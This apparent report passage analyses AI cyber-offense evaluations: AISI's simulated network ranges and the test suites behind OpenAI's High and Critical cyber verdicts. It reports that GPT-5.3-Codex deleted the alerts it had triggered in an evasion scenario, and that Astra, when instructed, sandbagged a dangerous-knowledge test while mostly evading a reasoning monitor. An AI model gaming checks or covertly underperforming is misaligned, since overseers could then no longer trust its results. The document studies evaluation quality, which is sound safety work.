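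AISI groups the 32 steps under nine milestones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says they run from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover. *Claude Mythos Is the First AI to Complete a Full Corporate Cyberattack*, on the personal blog monkfrom.earth, lists some of the later milestones from AISI's chart, including advanced persistence (keeping access) and infrastructure compromise. The range therefore seems to cover much of what an attacker does after breaking in.

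The totals alone leave a wide range of possible values for the balance index. If every milestone has at least one step, the index could range from 0.36, with 24 steps on one milestone, to 0.93, with three or four steps on each. To calculate the exact value, reviewers would need to know the number of steps per milestone and decide whether to count the milestones or the seven attack stages as the objectives.

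Even an exact value would describe the test's design, not the evidence that a set of runs produces. Imagine a linked attack with eight milestones of four steps each, which has a perfect index of 1. A model makes ten runs and always fails at step 12. It has then attempted 120 steps, 40 on each of the first three milestones and none on the other five. Webb's index for these attempts is still 1, because the formula ignores the empty milestones. With all eight counted, it falls to 0.375. (These figures are illustrative.)

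Designers of a linked attack therefore have to write late steps, but a model may not reach them. Evaluators should report how many runs reached each milestone, as well as how many completed it. If only two of ten runs reach the seventh milestone and both fail there, the test has two observations of that milestone, no more than the 40-task suite has for actions on objectives.

AISI had this problem with its other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office network. AISI accepted that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, but those results don't show whether the first version could have done the industrial part.

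The first version's failure still mattered for a threshold about autonomous attacks. But it left the most important question unanswered for a threshold about helping human attackers, who might already have access to the industrial equipment.

### One network and ten runs

Mythos Preview completed three of ten runs, which gives a 95% interval of 7% to 65% for its true completion rate. The newer checkpoint completed six of ten, for an interval of 26% to 88%. If both versions had a true completion rate of 45%, a gap of at least three completions would appear by chance in about a quarter of comparisons. The newer checkpoint was probably more capable, but its success on Cooling Tower is an important part of the evidence for that.

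For Opus 4.6's ten failures, the upper 95% bound is 26%, so it might have been able to finish occasionally.

AISI could narrow these intervals fairly cheaply by doing more runs. It says a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 20 extra runs would cost about $1,700. Ghanem mentions that AISI often has only a short time to test a model before release, which may be a bigger obstacle than the price.

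Repeating "The Last Ones" doesn't show how much a model's success would vary between networks because, in Miller's terms, ten runs are ten attempts at one task. CAISI notes that the range also contains an intentional attack path. If an early step on that path requires a skill that a model lacks, the model looks weak at everything after it, even if it could have attacked a slightly different network without that skill.

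AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its separate tasks, because it has far fewer ranges. This seems right for estimating how far one model trails another. For judging whether a model can carry out a whole attack, one confirmed completion is stronger evidence than a high score on separate tasks, as long as the simulated network isn't taken to represent a typical company's.

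### Missing defenders

"The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

The lack of defenders probably affects late steps more than early ones. A real attacker who is detected at step 5 might be locked out by step 15, so a system that finishes the simulation may have completed the late steps because no one responded to its earlier mistakes. A company could also detect an intruder and do nothing, in which case the simulation would be more realistic.

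*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, also calls for tests with active defenders and warns that networks without them may soon be too easy for models.

AISI has since built harder ranges. In December 2026, it published results for Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, according to AISI, Zero Energy is better protected than "The Last Ones" and its designers didn't plant a way through for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

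These results remove one objection to "The Last Ones", since the models had to find their own route through the network, but they don't show how the models would do against active defenders. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI responded to the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features.

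The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Both views are reasonable, because better tools or a larger budget could improve a model's results, while a capable security team could stop an attack that succeeded in the simulation.

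Without a planted route, there is no fixed sequence of steps, so evaluators can't easily count how many a model completed. GPT-5.6 Sol's zero could therefore reflect anything from an immediate failure to a near miss, unless evaluators define milestones that every successful attack has to pass.

### Starting midway

The obvious way to test late stages is to start some runs there. In one sense, all of AISI's runs on "The Last Ones" already begin partway through an attack, because the model starts with access to the network. Ghanem explains that attackers have many ways to get in, and AISI wanted to know what a model could do afterwards. The choice is sensible, but even ten completions out of ten would not show whether the model could get in by itself.

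A test's starting point can easily remove a stage of the attack, as happened in Zero Energy. AISI meant the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but a setup error let them reach internal systems directly, though still without login credentials. In a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI described this as an unintended start from "assumed compromise". The 23 successful runs are therefore strong evidence only about the attack inside this network, because the models did not have to complete the initial break-in.

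AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version. Because it runs its ranges on virtual machines, it could presumably also save the state of the network at each of the nine milestones in "The Last Ones" and start ten runs from each. At Opus 4.6's price, those 90 runs would cost at most about $7,700, and each milestone would have at least ten observations. SpecterOps, which helps AISI build its ranges, already offers scenarios that customers can run whole or only for specific obstacles, according to its sales page *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

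The difficulty is deciding what information the model should start with. A model that has worked through 20 steps has passwords, notes and information about the network's layout. It may also have a record full of dead ends that distract it. A fresh start with a tidy summary could make the next step easier than in a real attack, while one with no summary could make it harder. Evaluators could provide the actual notes from a run that got that far, or try several versions and report each separately.

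Such a start can be realistic. RAND observed one model building on another model's progress, which saved time and money. Criminals could likewise start from a network that someone else had already broken into, and a human attacker could use a model only for the part they find difficult. For those threats, a run that starts at step 20 may be more realistic than one that starts at step 1.

Evaluators still need complete runs to test a threshold for fully autonomous attacks, because a model that succeeds from each milestone may not be able to connect the stages. Runs that start midway would help explain failures. If a model usually finishes from step 12 but never reaches step 12 by itself, evaluators would know that one early obstacle is holding it back, and that a small improvement in the model or a little human help could be enough to complete the attack.

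## OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

AISI reports what a model did, but OpenAI also has to decide which safeguards its models need. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first it treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. In September, it judged GPT-6 Astra to be its first Critical model. OpenAI published many of the test results behind both decisions, so outsiders can estimate how much the choice of tests affected them.

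### How OpenAI defines High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two ways for a model to reach each level. In the table, a hardened system is one that its owners have set up to resist attack.

| Level | Whole-attack route | Vulnerability route |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened" targets | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations |
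| Critical | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal" | Finds and builds zero-day exploits of every severity, with no human help, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" |

The whole-attack route involves all seven stages of the attack chain. The vulnerability route mainly concerns exploitation. It also includes finding flaws and preparing the exploit, which reviewers might assign to reconnaissance or weaponization.

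Since either route is enough, a suite of only exploitation tasks could support the conclusion that a model has reached a level. It is harder to support the conclusion that a model has not reached it, because this means ruling out both routes, which requires evidence from the whole attack chain.

OpenAI has also described High more loosely, in a post on cyber resilience that includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model could do that without automating a whole attack, so on this reading a strong result at one resource-intensive stage might be enough for High.

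Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level. Experts or outside testers may then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has reached the level. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the safeguard standard for High "super vague", so deciding whether safeguards are adequate also takes judgment.

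### The tests behind the GPT-5.3-Codex verdict

OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High level. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it has no definitive evidence that the new model reaches High, but can't rule it out.

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and operating consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid discovery. It used one test for each skill.

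| Test | Skill | Size | How OpenAI scores it | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Finding and exploiting flaws | Not stated | At least one success in 12 attempts | About the same as GPT-5.3-Codex | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench (real flaws in web applications) | Consistency | 34 challenges | Average success per attempt | 87% | 90% |
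| Cyber Range (simulated networks) | Whole attacks | 15 scenarios | At least one success in 16 attempts | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI says excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for the High cyber level. Capture-the-flag puzzles test isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders who could interrupt an attack. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on every test, though its system card doesn't give the threshold values.

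CVE-Bench clearly belongs to exploitation, and so do most of the capture-the-flag puzzles. The network scenarios are harder to classify. Going by their short descriptions, 12 of the 15 involve moving from one machine to another, which is not a separate stage in the seven-stage chain. Two focus on command and control, three include collecting data, and two have evasion in their names. None of the descriptions mentions delivery.

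Reviewers could therefore calculate only a rough balance index. Without the puzzles, whose number is unknown, there are 49 tasks, 34 of them on exploitation. With one hit per task and all seven stages counted, the index can be at most 0.45. If each network scenario counted for three stages, the index could rise to 0.71, but only if none of those hits were on exploitation.

These values matter less than they would for a pooled score, because OpenAI set a separate threshold for each test. Success on 34 web challenges couldn't make up for failure in the network scenarios. System A, which passed the 40-task suite mainly by solving reconnaissance tasks, would probably have failed under this rule.

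However, OpenAI measured consistency only on web applications. In the network scenarios, a model that succeeded in 5% of its attempts would still have a 56% chance of passing a given scenario. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether GPT-5.3-Codex could operate consistently after breaking in.

### Whether other tests would have changed the February verdict

When a model has to pass every test, adding another can only make the High level harder to reach. Irregular also ran GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, its benchmark of connected attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. If OpenAI had made that a fourth required test, the model would have failed it and might have been rated below High. A more complete set of tests could have led to a less cautious rating.

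OpenAI knew about this result and still treated the model as High. That was reasonable, since a model that fails at long attacks could reach High through the vulnerability route.

The network scenarios probably decided the matter, because GPT-5.3-Codex was hardly better than its predecessor on the other two tests. It solved five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex had solved. If the models were equally capable and the scenarios independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. (The card's text credits an older model with the one scenario that GPT-5.3-Codex lost, but its table and totals support this count.)

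The records of the attempts are more convincing than the count. In one scenario, earlier models had to be told key details about a program before they could exploit it, while GPT-5.3-Codex worked them out by itself.

The records also show that GPT-5.3-Codex at first completed one of the scenarios counted as a failure. The scenario tested evading detection, and the model set off too many alerts, then found a way to delete them. OpenAI closed this unintended route, and the model failed from then on. Google counted two such shortcuts as successes in Gemini 3 Pro's total. By that rule, GPT-5.3-Codex might have scored 13 of 15.

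A different set of tests might not have shown the improvement at all. On Irregular's tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86% in simulated network attacks, 72% in vulnerability research and 53% in evasion. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular ran the models with different software, so the comparison isn't exact, but evaluators using only these tasks would have had little reason to put the newer model at a higher level.

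More evasion tasks would probably have lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's scores without removing OpenAI's doubt, so OpenAI would likely have reached the same precautionary verdict with a more even suite. The earlier verdict on GPT-5.2-Codex could have changed more easily. OpenAI says that model lacked the necessary consistency, yet it scored only three percentage points below GPT-5.3-Codex on the consistency test, a difference of about three in 102 attempts. The network results may also have counted against it, but outsiders can't tell without the threshold values.

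### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company immediately paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. The table combines the tests in that post with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A dash means that neither source gives the score in its text. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

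| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in V8 | 41 | – | 100% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | Exploit more recent V8 flaws | 20 | – | – |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | 183 | – | – |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into working exploits | 869 | – | – |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 262 | 68.7% | 99.2% |
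| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 22 | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real products | 226 | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks | 10 | 6 solved | 9 solved |
| Atomic Challenges (Irregular) | Solve separate tasks | 22 | – | 20 solved |

OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench because they had become too easy. Its new list of automated tests doesn't include the Cyber Range either. The six tests that OpenAI ran itself cover less of the attack chain than the February tests did. Their 1,397 tasks are all on finding flaws, exploiting them or analysing programs.

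If reviewers counted all 1,397 tasks as exploitation, Webb's index would be a perfect 1, but the suite would fail the range criterion because it would cover only one of the seven stages.

This concentration makes sense for the vulnerability route, though. OpenAI summarises the verdict by saying that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. This describes the vulnerability route, which is enough on its own for the verdict.

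For this route, it matters more whether the tests cover enough kinds of system. Outside SRE-Bench, 425 of the 1,135 tasks concern JavaScript engines, 502 concern other C and C++ programs, and 186 concern the Linux kernel. The other 22 are in Sandbox Bench. With these four groups as objectives, the index is 0.68. The tasks include no industrial control systems, although OpenAI counts disruption of industrial systems among the catastrophic scenarios it considers when planning its safeguards.

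Sandbox Bench has 14 tasks on programs that read files, five on runtimes (software that runs other programs) and three on network gateways, which gives an index of just under 0.70. Astra solved five of the file-reading tasks, four of the runtime tasks and one of the gateway tasks, for a pooled score of 45.5%. The unweighted average of its scores in the three categories is 49.7%, so the uneven spread lowered its score by about four points.

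### The evidence that carried the Critical verdict

High scores on known flaws couldn't establish that Astra can develop zero-day exploits. OpenAI also suspects that the perfect ExploitBench score is too high, because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built the internal version with flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. While working on the internal version, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

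The expert-led assessments come closest to the definition. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, a few standard tools and a goal. They could supervise the model for safety and check its results, but not offer ideas. Astra produced a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. In a similar assessment, it gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

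Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used another of its models to find two unreported flaws in Chrome that an attacker could combine. OpenAI still rated that model High rather than Critical, apparently because the Critical definition requires a model to work without human intervention.

Irregular's results only partly support the verdict. Astra found zero-day flaws affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular and OpenAI may use "hardened" differently, but the definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's expert-led evidence shows success on two.

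There was less evidence for the whole-attack route. Astra solved nine of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once and succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average. AISI's later range results are consistent with this. Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 separate tasks, but that total does not show its weakness in evasion. It averaged 52% in evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.3-Codex in February, compared with 100% in vulnerability research and in simulated network attacks.

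More tasks on the later stages of an attack would not have changed the verdict, because failures at those stages don't negate a working exploit. Tests on more kinds of hardened system might have changed it. If Astra had failed on most of them, "cannot rule out" would have been the more accurate wording. That wording would have made less practical difference than it suggests, because OpenAI began applying its stricter controls in August, before it was sure of the verdict.

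### Whether precaution makes balance less important

Someone at OpenAI could argue that balance across attack stages hardly matters for verdicts reached this way. If doubt counts as a reason for stronger safeguards, a gap in the tests should lead to more caution rather than a missed danger. Experts can also notice what a suite lacks and investigate it directly, as they did with the browser. On this view, a team with limited time should test the most worrying ability thoroughly instead of writing tasks for every stage.

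This is a good argument for how OpenAI handled Astra. It works less well for models that OpenAI places below a level, because OpenAI doesn't apply the precaution automatically. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only after the model passed every threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex failed at least one and stayed below High, although the same limited tests could hardly rule out everything it might do. A gap or an unlucky result at one stage can therefore keep OpenAI from applying the precaution to a model.

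Experts can spread their attention unevenly too. OpenAI's experts chose a browser and an operating system for their own long assessments of Astra, and both concern the same part of an attack as the automated tests. Outsiders can also check a list of tasks more easily than a judgement, particularly when a company has good reasons to withhold the details.

Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended, including for people who defend computer systems. Better evidence about which attack stages a model can carry out might allow narrower restrictions.

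Verdicts that a model is below a level may also become harder to defend as models improve. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't mean that it underperforms by choice. But OpenAI thinks it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly chose to underperform. Adding tasks or spreading them more evenly over attack stages would not solve that problem.

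### Changes up to December 2026

OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress.

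The September verdict still used the 2025 definitions, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version of the framework by December. The company delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, then judged them sufficient for release. But it made that judgement before publishing the update it had expected to finish first.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber risk partly as significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. Evaluators using that definition would need to know which stages hold attackers back, so results by stage would be more useful to them.

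OpenAI's cyber levels seem not to have changed further by December, although the company released another security model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, on 5 November. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards. If OpenAI published the safety cases, outsiders could check whether the evidence for a "below Critical" verdict covers both routes.
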